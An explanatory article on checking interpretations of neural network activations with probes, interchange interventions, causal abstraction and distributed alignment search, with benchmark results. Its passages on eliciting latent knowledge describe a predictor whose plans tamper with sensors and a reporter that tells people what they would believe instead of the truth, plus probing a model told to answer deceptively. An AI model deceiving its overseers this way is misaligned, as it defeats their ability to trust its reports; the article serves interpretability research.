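# Checking explanations of a model's internal representations by counterfactual intervention

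## What does a translator of a model's internal states do, and why is accuracy not enough to trust it?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network has learned and how it turns an input into an output. Much of their work concludes that a part of the network's internal state represents a particular thing. For example, one pattern of numbers might represent the tense of a sentence, and another whether a statement is true. These explanations can be wrong. One way to check them is counterfactual intervention, in which a researcher changes the internal state partway through a computation, lets the network continue, and compares the outcome with the one the explanation implies.

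A neural network computes in layers. Each layer uses weights set by training to turn the list of numbers it receives into a new list. The list at one layer (and, in a language model, at one position in the text) is an *activation*, and these lists make up the model's internal state. An activation often contains thousands of numbers. No engineer decided what any of them should mean, because training adjusted the weights only to produce good outputs. The *predictor* is the model whose activations somebody wants to understand. It might predict the next word of a text or the next minute of a video.

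A *translator* is any map from those activations to concepts that a person understands. Some translators are formulas, and others are language models that describe the activations in English. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls a translator a "reporter".

The simplest translator is the *probe*, a small model trained to predict one property from another model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method. For a model *f*, let *f*ₗ(*x*) be the activation at layer *l* on input *x*. Researchers collect these activations for many inputs, label each input with a property *z*, and train a classifier *g* to predict *z* from *f*ₗ(*x*). In Belinkov's example, *f* classifies the sentiment of a text, and *g* predicts parts of speech from *f*'s activations. High accuracy on new inputs shows that the property can be recovered from the activations. According to *Understanding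 AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and identified many kinds of information that activations contain. It is less clear what we can conclude from these findings.

Some doubts concern the probe itself. A flexible classifier can memorise which words go with which labels, and probes recover a good deal even from networks with random weights. Belinkov describes a control for memorisation that assigns random labels to the words, trains the same kind of probe on them, and subtracts that probe's score from the score on the real labels. Hewitt and Liang, who devised the control, call the difference *selectivity*, and it is low when the probe has mostly memorised. But even high selectivity doesn't show whether the model *f* uses the information that the probe *g* found, which is the more important question. The probing procedure doesn't test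 this because it no longer involves the model's own task once the activations are recorded.

### What it means for a model to use something

"Use" is a causal word, and causal models give it a precise sense. A *causal model* is a set of variables with rules saying how each one depends on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains the idea with a gas grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
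- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat's doneness from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The other inputs are 1 for yes and 0 for no. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done.

To *intervene* on a variable is to replace its rule with a chosen value, leave every other rule alone and recompute. If we replace the rule for the flame with Flame = 1 (in the encyclopedia's example, by using kerosene and a match, regardless of the knob's setting), the meat comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3, because changes only travel forward through the rules. The same calculation determines whether a *counterfactual* is true in the model. "If the flame had been low, the meat would have been rare" is true, because setting the flame to 1 sets the meat to 1.

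If somebody watches a grill only on evenings when the gas is connected, the igniter works and there is meat on it, the gas level, flame and doneness will always match. A probe on the meat would then predict the gas level with perfect accuracy, yet swapping in a rare steak would not change the gas level. We therefore need an intervention, not just high accuracy, to distinguish a cause from a by-product.

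A neural network is unusually easy to intervene on. It is already a causal model, in the sense that it computes every activation from earlier ones by a known rule, and a researcher can overwrite any activation and rerun the rest of the computation.

### Information that is present but idle

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested a property they could be confident the model had no use for. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense. The probe scored 82.8% on one typical network and 82.9% on a network of the same design trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs, where chance was 50%. Much of the tense information came from the word vectors, which had been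 trained earlier on other text. When networks of the same design started from random word vectors instead, the score fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

Those networks are small and old, but larger models show something similar. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked six open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters to count identical items in a long string, and looked for the running count inside them. A linear readout (a weighted sum of the activation's numbers) recovered the count at every depth they tried. In early layers, the readout rounded to a whole number was right 69% to 96% of the time. They then replaced the readable quantity with values for other counts at the last position of the prompt, where the answer comes out. The answer stayed the same almost everywhere, in every model.

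The count may still affect the answer, though. When Dai and Fan shifted it across the positions of the items, at middle depth, the answer changed in three of the six models. So a claim that a model uses some piece of information has to specify where the model uses it. The probe at the last position accurately detected the count there, but was a poor guide to where the model uses it.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a single successful probe. It reads truth from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model that was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of recurring components called features, and ranked the features in two ways: by how closely they align with the probe, and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. The top hundred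 features in each ranking had twelve in common. Removing sixteen shared features flipped the answer on 13% of statements, and removing fifty-four flipped 27%. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The probe's direction as a whole does affect the model's behaviour, but most of what the probe relies on does not drive the answer, and nobody could have seen that from its accuracy or its weights.

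### The SmartVault

An idle probe is at least correct about the inputs it is given. A translator can also answer every checkable question correctly but be wrong on important questions that nobody can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an ARC report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), gives the standard illustration.

A diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators too complicated for a person to operate. A predictor takes in the camera feed and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would show afterwards. A search procedure tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people. But some sequences look good because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. More cameras might help for a while, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan could get around those too. Christiano and colleagues do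 not want to rely on adding cameras for that reason, and because they dislike the prospect of an arms race against one's own security system.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes questioning the predictor directly. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond *because* a robber will interfere with it, the predictor must somehow represent the interference in its internal state. The paper uses "knows" in this sense. The missing part is a translator that can use that state to answer the question "Is the diamond still in the room?"

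To reason about what such a translator might learn, the report supposes that the predictor and the human each think using a Bayes net. A *Bayes net* is a set of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has probabilities for its values, given the values of the variables that point to it. Inference means fixing the observed values and computing the probabilities of the rest. The arrows need only show which probabilities depend on which, though in a causal model they also specify what an intervention would do. Both nets include the videos and the actions, but all the variables in between may differ. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

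ARC wants the *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's own variables, after inference, into the human's. To locate the diamond, it searches the points in space for the one with the diamond, then looks up which of the human's options covers that point.

The translator that ARC fears is the *human simulator*. It ignores nearly everything in the predictor's state and uses only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part to work out what a person would believe after seeing them. That belief can be wrong even if the person reasons correctly. Suppose a person thinks a theft has a 10% chance and invisible camera tampering a 1% chance, independently, and that the video will show a diamond if the diamond is there or if somebody has tampered with the camera. The video then shows a diamond with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901, and the chance of a theft given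 that video is 0.001 / 0.901, about one in nine hundred. The person answers that the diamond is in the room, and so does the human simulator. But the probability of theft may be 99% according to the predictor's variables, which cover what this particular sequence of actions does to the camera.

The direct translator and the human simulator are hard to tell apart in training. People can label only scenarios they understand, and in those scenarios what a person believes matches what the predictor's state implies. Both translators therefore answer every training question correctly and have the same loss (the error score that training tries to reduce). If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them, while the direct translator's correct answers are marked wrong.

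Christiano and colleagues try to break the tie with better data. A person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then supplies the labels, because the operator knows what really happened. A translator that simulates an ordinary onlooker now does worse, but one that makes the best possible inferences with human concepts still does well, because human concepts can describe any trick a human operator can devise. This second translator fails only later, when a plan exploits physics that no human understands. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the Alignment Research Center therefore suspects that better data will not be enough, and that training has to depend on the model's structure as well as its answers. Intervening on the predictor's state is one way to make training depend on that structure.

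A predictor good enough to anticipate human behaviour may already have computed what people will believe. If it has, a linear probe trained on human labels can read off those beliefs, even though the probe is far too small to simulate a person.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about this tie. Its example is a model that learns to say whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. "Say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" are both perfect policies in training, but they give different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorem covers any training method that judges models by their behaviour and does not favour one equally capable model over another. If the evaluator makes no errors in training but would make some elsewhere, such a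 method may produce a model that predicts the evaluator's answers instead of reporting the truth. This result is weaker than the title suggests, because the theorem doesn't say how likely that outcome is, and actual training probably does favour some equally capable models over others. Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious which translator gradient descent, the usual training procedure, would find. Still, the theorem shows that a perfect score is not enough to establish that a translator can be trusted.

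Friedl and colleagues also distinguish truthful answers, which match the world, from honest ones, which are the most probable according to the model's own picture of the world. A direct translator is honest in this sense, so when the predictor is wrong about the diamond, a faithful translation is false. Accuracy then misleads in the opposite direction, because a test against the facts penalizes the translator for being faithful.

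### Role and meaning

We need to ask both whether a state plays the role in the model's computation that the explanation describes, and whether it stands for the thing in the world that the explanation names. These questions are easy to confuse. The tense probe is labeled correctly, but it fails on role because the network doesn't use the information the probe reads.

High probe accuracy is evidence of representation only in a weak sense. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several disciplines, describes the least demanding one as any internal state that carries information about something, whether or not the information affects behaviour. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement.

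Meaning is the harder of the two, because different things can be correlated in all the available data. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes how Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to detect true statements and then tested them on negated ones. The probes did badly, even when the training set included other negated statements. They had probably learned to detect something that correlates with truth in the training examples but stops doing so once a "not" appears. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) produced this effect on purpose, using activations that lacked a concept's own feature but contained another feature correlated with it. With no correlation, the probe scored about 50%, as it should, but its score rose as the correlation grew.

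Philosophers have an older version of this problem. Suppose a state is active when a dog is in view, and one day bad light makes a horse set it off. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the question of why that state should count as representing a dog, rather than a horse or a dog seen under ideal conditions. Looking at what causes the state doesn't help, because the horse did cause it. According to one family of answers, a state's meaning depends partly on its function, which is what the system is set up to do with it. If that is right, an intervention that provides evidence about a state's role also provides some evidence about its meaning.

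Counterfactual intervention can fail to expose a false label. Suppose a translator finds the state that determines whether the SmartVault's predicted video shows a diamond, and labels it "the diamond is in the room". Overwriting the state removes the diamond from the predicted video, as the label would lead us to expect. The state does affect the video, but it represents what the video shows rather than what is in the room. The label is therefore false only when the diamond is gone but still appears on screen.

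## How does an intervention test a translation?

If a researcher overwrites part of a network's state and the output changes, that part matters to the output. This is only weak support for a particular translation of the part, because overwriting almost anything important will change the output somehow. A more demanding test uses the translation to predict exactly what the new output will be. In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher makes this prediction with a small causal model and takes the replacement state from a second run of the same network on a different input.

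### One swap, step by step

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. Suppose somebody thinks that the network adds the first two and then adds the third to their sum. To test this, they:

1. write the idea down as a causal model, with a variable *S* = *x* + *y* and an output *S* + *z*
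2. choose an alignment, which means picking a part of the network's state, *L*, that should stand for *S*
3. run the network on a *source* input, say (4, 5, 6), and record the numbers in *L*
4. run it on a *base* input, say (1, 2, 3), but overwrite *L* with the recorded numbers and let the later layers finish
5. make the same change in the causal model, where *S* becomes 4 + 5 = 9, *z* stays at 3 and the output is 12
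6. compare the two outputs.

The swap succeeds if the network outputs 12. Without a swap, the network outputs 6 on the base and 15 on the source, so it can't reach 12 by ignoring the new numbers or by answering the source question. If *L* held the sum of all three numbers and the later layers just passed it on, the output would be 15.

The alignment translates one pattern of numbers in *L* as "the first two inputs add up to 9". The researcher never has to decode the 9 from the pattern, because running the causal model on (4, 5, 6) supplies it. However, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the network might produce the same pattern for two inputs with different sums. The pattern would then have no consistent translation, and the alignment would be wrong.

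A researcher could also set *L* to zero or add noise to it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) mentions an argument for swapping instead, that *L* then only takes values that some real input produces. The combination of *L* from one input with everything else from another may still be new to the network, as in the next example.

### A network that is always right and still fails

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turn the test into a score called *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA). It is the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same answer. For a variable *V*, aligned with a part *A* of the network, and *n* possible inputs:

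IIA = (1/*n*²) Σ_b Σ_s **1**[ C(*b*; *V* ← *V*(*s*)) = N(*b*; *A* ← *A*(*s*)) ]

The sums run over every base *b* and every source *s*. C(*b*; *V* ← *V*(*s*)) is the causal model's output on the base when *V* is set to the value it has on the source. N(*b*; *A* ← *A*(*s*)) is the network's output on the base when *A* is set to the value it has on the source. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so those terms only test the network's ordinary behaviour.

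The paper's smallest example is a network that computes AND: it should answer True only if both of its inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes two hidden numbers from the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂:

- *h*₁ = 0.45*x*₁ + 0.05*x*₂
- *h*₂ = 0.05*x*₁ + 0.50*x*₂

It answers True if *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1 is above zero. It gets all four inputs right:

| Input | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1 | Answer |
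|---|---|---|---|---|
| (True, True) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| (True, False) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| (False, True) | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| (False, False) | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |

The obvious causal model has a variable *V*₁ for the first input, a variable *V*₂ for the second, and the output *V*₁ AND *V*₂. The obvious alignment matches *h*₁ with *V*₁ and *h*₂ with *V*₂. A probe would support this alignment. The value of *h*₁ is at least 0.45 whenever the first input is true and at most 0.05 otherwise, so a threshold on *h*₁ identifies the first input perfectly.

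Now suppose the base is (False, True), the source is (True, False), and we swap *V*₁. In the causal model, *V*₁ becomes True and *V*₂ is already True, so the output should be True. In the network, *h*₁ becomes 0.45 and *h*₂ stays at 0.50. The total is 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, and the network outputs False.

The table shows why. The network gets (True, True) right only because each hidden number also includes 0.05 from the other input. Together, these contributions raise the total from 0.95 to 1.05, just over the threshold. The swap removes both, because it takes *h*₁ from a run where the second input was false and leaves *h*₂ from a run where the first input was false. No ordinary input produces this pair of hidden numbers, so no test of behaviour would have revealed the problem.

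There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, which makes 32 swaps. The network fails six of them and scores 26/32, or 81.25%. In four of the six, the total is exactly zero, which counts as False. If zero counted as True, the score would be 93.75%.

The 81.25% accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds. The causal model predicts False for 24 of the 32 swaps and True for the other eight. The network matches all 24 False predictions but only two of the True ones, and a network that always answered False would score 75%. Accuracy therefore means little unless we know what a useless alignment would score on the same swaps.

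Geiger, Wu and colleagues then adjust the weights slightly, with a single training step on a failed swap. The new network gives the same answers as the old one to all four inputs but passes all 32 swaps. In the swap above, its total is about 0.13 instead of −0.05. So two networks can give the same answers in ordinary use even though the same explanation is true of only one of them.

### Causal abstraction

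A causal model that passed every possible test of this kind would be a *causal abstraction* of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define several versions of this relation. The one that suits neural networks, *constructive abstraction*, starts from an alignment with two parts:

- Each variable of the causal model gets its own group of the network's variables. The groups don't overlap, and the alignment ignores any network variables left over.
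- Each group gets a function that turns its numbers into a value of the matching variable.

Together, these functions make up a map τ from complete states of the network to complete states of the causal model. They also give a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the causal model. Write *L* for the network, *H* for the causal model, and *L*ᵢ for the network under an intervention *i*. Then *H* is a constructive abstraction of *L* if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

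τ(Solve(*L*ᵢ)) = Solve(*H*_ω(i))

where "Solve" means computing the values of all the variables. In words, there are two ways to get from an intervention on the network to a description in human terms. One can carry out the intervention, let the network finish and translate the result. Or one can translate the intervention first and work out its consequences in the causal model. The causal model is an abstraction of the network if both routes always lead to the same place.

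This is a strict condition, and checking it in full is practical only for small systems, not for language models, whose input can be any text. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues check it for a task with two pairs of shapes, where each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The network has to output true if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and false otherwise. The causal model has one variable for each pair, which records whether its shapes match. With three shapes in four places there are 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to choose a base and one source. Swapping both variables at once, each from its own source, gives 531,441 combinations. A network with weights they chose by hand passes all of these tests.

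Interchange intervention accuracy relaxes the definition. Researchers usually estimate it from a sample of pairs, and it compares only the final outputs, while the definition compares every variable in the causal model. It is also an average, so a causal model that is badly wrong in rare cases can still score well. Other measures of approximate abstraction are stricter. One uses only the worst disagreement over all interventions, and the AND network fails by that measure.

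Because the test compares only outputs, two causal models that predict the same answers after a swap get the same accuracy, however differently they work inside. Muratore and Mathis (2026) emphasise this in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. In the addition example, swapping *S* tests what the network does with the sum of the first two numbers, but not how it arrived at that sum.

### Scores on language models

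Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods on the same tasks. One half covers *circuits*, the subsets of a network's components that produce a behaviour. The other half supplies causal models, and researchers try to find the part of a language model that represents a given variable in them. Researchers can practise on public examples, but the official score comes from a private test set. The language models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B (B means billion parameters), though not every task uses all four.

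Several of the tasks are multiple-choice. In one set, the prompt contains the answer, as in "A box is brown. What color is a box?" Another set, the easier part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), consists of school science questions. For both, the causal model finds the position of the correct option and then looks up the letter printed there.

A well-chosen pair of questions can show whether the swapped part stands for the correct option's position or its letter. In an example from Muratore and Mathis, the base question has options labelled X, C, P and A, and the second is correct, so the answer is C. Suppose the source question has options K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. After the swap, the model should answer A, the base's fourth option, if the swapped part stands for the position, and D if it stands for the letter.

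A third task, RAVEL, concerns facts about cities, and its variables are a city's continent, country and language. Half of the base prompts ask about the attribute that the researcher swaps and half ask about another one, so a good swap has to change some answers and leave others alone. A two-digit addition task tests for a variable that carries the one. In all of these tasks, Mueller and colleagues leave out every pair in which the model gets either input wrong, so their scores describe only how models reach correct answers.

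An activation usually holds many things at once, so most methods swap only the component of it that lies along certain chosen directions:

*h*_new = *P* *h*_source + (*I* − *P*) *h*_base

Here *P* keeps the component along those directions and *I* − *P* keeps everything else. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), the best method in MIB overall, finds the directions by training. The table shows DAS's accuracy, in per cent, at the best layer of each model. The figures in brackets are the accuracies Muratore and Mathis measured in 2026 using the same number of randomly chosen directions.

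| Variable | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions: position | 93 (33) | 91 (33) | 100 (33) |
| Colour questions: letter | 97 (28) | 100 (31) | 95 (18) |
| Science questions: position | 88 (33) | 84 (33) | – |
| Science questions: letter | 94 (27) | 99 (28) | – |
| City's continent | 85 | 83 | – |
| City's country | 67 | 64 | – |
| City's language | 70 | 70 | – |
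| Addition: carried one | 35 (26) | 65 (26) | – |

Random directions probably score 33% on position because of how Mueller and colleagues made the pairs. Some pairs differ in the correct position, some in the letters, and some in both. When only the letters differ, swapping the position should not change the answer, so a swap that has no effect is scored as correct on all of those pairs.

The results for position are more informative than those for the letter, even though the letter scores are higher. Late in the network, the activation at the last word of the prompt largely determines the answer, so replacing the whole activation there transfers the source's letter without isolating anything. This swap scores 99% or 100% on the letter in every model. On position in the colour questions, it scores 77% in Gemma and 68% in Llama. DAS scores 93% and 91%, so its trained directions have separated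 the position from the other contents of the activation.

*Circuit Condensation*, a 2026 paper about concentrating a behaviour in fewer components, shows a similar gap between variables near the output and variables further back. It tests one of the best-studied behaviours of any language model, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The accepted account, worked out by earlier researchers, is that some components in GPT-2 suppress the repeated name and feed others that write the remaining name into the output. In the paper's tests on unmodified GPT-2, swapping the output variable gave the predicted answer 99.5% of the time, but swapping the variable assigned to the suppressing components did so only 64.5% of the time.

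Newer methods have raised some of MIB's scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues describe a competition based on the benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). One team entered the half about causal variables, using methods that extended DAS with non-linear functions. On Llama, the best accuracy rose from 64% to 79% for a city's country and from 70% to 79% for its language. In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a method that uses regions of activation space instead of single directions beat MIB's unsupervised methods and often came close to those that train on the causal model's predictions.

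There is less room to improve on the multiple-choice variables, where Muratore and Mathis reached between 89% and 100% at the best layer in November 2026. Their method needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change the answer. It did about as well as DAS when both had the same data and training time.

The score also depends on how researchers run the search. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) ran DAS on Gemma's colour questions with five random seeds, looking only at the last token of the prompt. They got 92% for position, close to MIB's figure, but 87% for the letter, compared with MIB's 97%. Their search through all 26 layers took eight and a half hours. A quicker method for choosing the layer cut this to 25 minutes but lowered average accuracy by about two points.

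All of these scores come from open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and researchers were still using the same few models in late 2026. The scores are better evidence about the method than about the much larger models most people use.

### What a pass shows

A high score, well above what random directions achieve, is evidence that the aligned part of the network carries the variable's value and that later layers use that value as the causal model describes. A probe can support only the first claim. The score is also evidence that the part carries little else that affects the answer, provided the pairs would have exposed any such extra information. Chang and colleagues check this on one of their tasks by reporting separate scores for pairs where the variable changes and pairs where it stays the same. A swap that does nothing gets a perfect score when the variable stays the same but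 fails when it changes.

A translation's score on the tested pairs may not show how well it will do on others. Muratore and Mathis found directions for the answer's position in Gemma using colour questions with capital letters as labels, and the translation passed its test on that format. They then kept the directions fixed and changed the labels. With lowercase letters in both questions, every swap worked. When the source had digits for labels and the base had letters, 92% to 96% of swaps worked. But when the base had digits, only 45% to 49% worked, although Gemma answers 95% of such questions correctly. Muratore and Mathis conclude that the model doesn't rely on these directions alone when the options are labelled with digits.

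Chang and colleagues point out that high accuracy on the tested pairs doesn't establish an exact abstraction. Some passes are also spurious, because a swap can produce the predicted answer through a mechanism unrelated to the variable.

Passing an intervention test can help show what a model believes, because the expected answer can come from the model's own judgment instead of the truth. Muratore and Mathis tried this with Gemma on science questions. In 111 of their test pairs, Gemma had answered the source question incorrectly. With directions trained on Gemma's own answers, the swap made it give the same wrong answer to the base question in 85.9% of these pairs. The rate fell to 72.1% when they trained the directions on the correct answers instead. The first set of directions therefore tracks the model's conclusions better, which is what a faithful translation should do. The second set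 still scored slightly higher on MIB's own measure, 71.5% against 70.0%, because that measure rewards the correct answer.

### What a fail shows

A failed test counts against a combination of claims: that the network computes something like the causal model, that the variable is in the chosen place, and that the alignment reads it in the right form. We can't tell from the score alone which claim is false. In the RAVEL results, an accuracy of 64% for a city's country could have meant that Llama doesn't represent the country separately. Then a different kind of alignment scored 79% on the same model, so the earlier method may have caused at least some of the failures. Arad and colleagues are also cautious about the higher score, since a sufficiently flexible alignment can compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the network.

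An explanation can fail the test even when the information is present. In the AND network, *h*₁ always distinguishes a true first input from a false one. The explanation fails because the rest of the network doesn't use *h*₁ exactly as the causal model uses *V*₁.

The low scores for addition are harder to attribute to the alignment. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no variable for the carried one, or may represent it in a form that directions can't capture. The team in the 2025 competition tried a non-linear alignment on Llama and got the same 65% as DAS, and Muratore and Mathis got 64%. When several methods fail on the same task, the fault is more likely to be in the causal model, and the next step is to propose a different account of how the network adds.

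## How can a translator be trained on interventions?

When a swap makes the network give a different answer from the one the causal model predicts, the difference is an error, and training can reduce errors. Researchers have used this error to train:

- the alignment map, while the network and the causal model stay fixed
- the predictor itself, while the alignment map and the causal model stay fixed
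- a separate explainer, while the predictor stays fixed.

A low error is evidence about the original network if training changed only the alignment map, but about a new network if training changed the predictor. If a separate explainer was trained, what a low error shows depends on what the explainer had to get right.

### Searching for an alignment map

The simplest alignments match each variable with its own neurons (single numbers in the activation). But training gives a network no particular reason to store one variable per neuron. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with another small network that computes AND:

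- *h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂
- *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The network outputs True if *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.8 is above zero, which is correct for all four inputs. Suppose the base is (False, True), the source is (True, True), and we swap *h*₁. The causal model predicts True, but the total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs False.

These weights only rotate the point (*x*₁, *x*₂) by 20 degrees. Rotating (*h*₁, *h*₂) back by 20 degrees gives coordinates that are exactly *x*₁ and *x*₂. Swapping the first rotated coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives hidden numbers of 0.60 and 1.28. The total is now 0.08, and the network outputs True. The causal model was right about this network, and only the alignment was wrong.

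DAS, the method behind the table of scores in the previous section, finds such a rotation by training. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of coordinates, *k*, and starts with an arbitrary rotation matrix *R*. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and record both activations.
2. Multiply both activations by *R*.
3. Replace the first *k* rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source.
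4. Rotate back and let the later layers finish.
5. Compare the output with the causal model's prediction and adjust *R* to reduce the difference.

The quantity to minimise is

Loss(*R*) = Σ_b Σ_s CE[ C(*b*; *V* ← *V*(*s*)), N_R(*b*, *s*) ]

where C is the causal model's answer after the swap, as before, and N_R is the network's output after steps 1 to 4. CE is the cross-entropy, which here means minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the causal model's answer. Training uses this probability because it changes smoothly as *R* changes, while interchange intervention accuracy jumps only when an answer flips. If the causal model has several variables, each gets its own block of rotated coordinates and its own source.

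Geiger and colleagues tried this on the two-pair matching task from the previous section. They trained small networks to do the task perfectly, then compared three causal models that all solve it. The table shows the best accuracy in the first hidden layer. Chance is about 0.5.

| Variables in the causal model | DAS | Search over groups of neurons | Neurons closest to the DAS rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
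| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

A researcher limited to individual neurons would have wrongly concluded that the network doesn't compute whether each pair matches. The DAS figures are slightly inflated, since they come from the training pairs and are the best of three runs. The search can also exploit accidental structure. In a network with random weights, it raised accuracy when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input, though not when the layer was small.

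Geiger and colleagues also found that a set of directions can score perfectly and still be mislabeled. They trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". DAS found a set of directions for the variable "the first word entails the second", and swapping them always produced the predicted output. But a second rotation, applied only within those directions, split them into parts that represented the individual words, with up to 98% accuracy. The directions therefore stored the two words, not the relation between them. The swaps had succeeded because copying both words also copies their relation. The same check on the matching task scored 51%, so that network had stored whether the pair matched and discarded the objects.

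### What later versions changed

Much of the later work removes choices that the researcher had to make by hand, starting with the number of coordinates. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes a later version that gives the rotated coordinates adjustable masks, which start soft and sharpen during training until each coordinate is either included or excluded. Muratore and Mathis describe two further extensions. One trains on several attributes together, so that swapping a city's continent does not change its language, and the other uses a second network to search across positions in the text. Chang and colleagues choose the location before training any rotation by comparing the effects of changing each variable in the causal model with the effects of changing each candidate part of the network.

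A search that learns how many coordinates to use can still fail to find the variable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes such a search for the carried digit in four-digit arithmetic. In two checkpoints of a language model, the search selected just over half of the 4,096 available dimensions. Swaps produced the exact predicted answer on only one of 64 new pairs for one checkpoint and eight of 64 for the other. Accuracy was about as low on the pairs used for tuning, so poor generalisation doesn't explain the failure.

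Muratore and Mathis take the expected answers from the frozen network's own probabilities, whereas DAS gets them by running a causal model that someone must first write as a program. Suppose the network gives 70% to the label of the second option in a multiple-choice question and 5% to each of the other three labels. Rescaled to add up to one, that is 0.82 for the second position and 0.06 for each of the others. When this question is the source, training adjusts the directions until the network gives the same split across the base question's four positions.

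They also measured how much carefully matching the pairs helped. On colour questions in Gemma, shuffling which source went with which base lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, while drawing the sources from a narrower pool lowered it by 5.6 points. Accuracy was 90.8% with random pairs from all 383 usable questions, compared with 91.4% for matched pairs with the causal model's answers, so variety among the sources mattered much more than the matching.

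The method still requires understanding the task. For the carried one in addition, the list of possible answers contains the sums with and without the carry, so writing the list means solving the problem. The method also does worse than DAS on facts about cities, where the network spreads its probability over many answers.

Each of these methods returns one alignment and an average score. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) adds a step that shows which inputs the alignment works for. After running DAS, it draws a graph with a point for each input and joins two inputs if the swap succeeds in both directions. The explanation holds within each cluster of joined inputs, and the remaining inputs need a better explanation. This is more useful than an average for deciding whether to trust a translation of a particular input.

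### Changing the predictor to fit the explanation

In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues reduce the same kind of error by changing the network. They call this *interchange intervention training* (IIT). The researcher decides in advance which part of the network, *A*, should stand for the variable *V*. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to minimise

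Loss(θ) = Σ_b Σ_s Loss[ C(*b*; *V* ← *V*(*s*)), N_θ(*b*; *A* ← *A*(*s*)) ]

Training backpropagates the loss through both the source run and the base run, so the weights before the swap receive an update from each. Researchers can add this loss to the ordinary task loss.

One task uses four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit is a pointer to one of the others: 0 to 3 selects the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The network has to name the selected digit. Suppose the source has a 5 in the top left. After the source's values replace the base's in the part assigned to the pointer, the network should name the base's bottom-left digit. Training on many such swaps makes the later layers treat that part as a pointer.

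Geiger and colleagues compared IIT with multi-task training. Multi-task training attaches a probe to the network and changes the weights until the probe succeeds, even if later layers don't use the information it reads. On this task and two language tasks, networks trained with IIT generalised best to new kinds of input and matched the causal model most closely.

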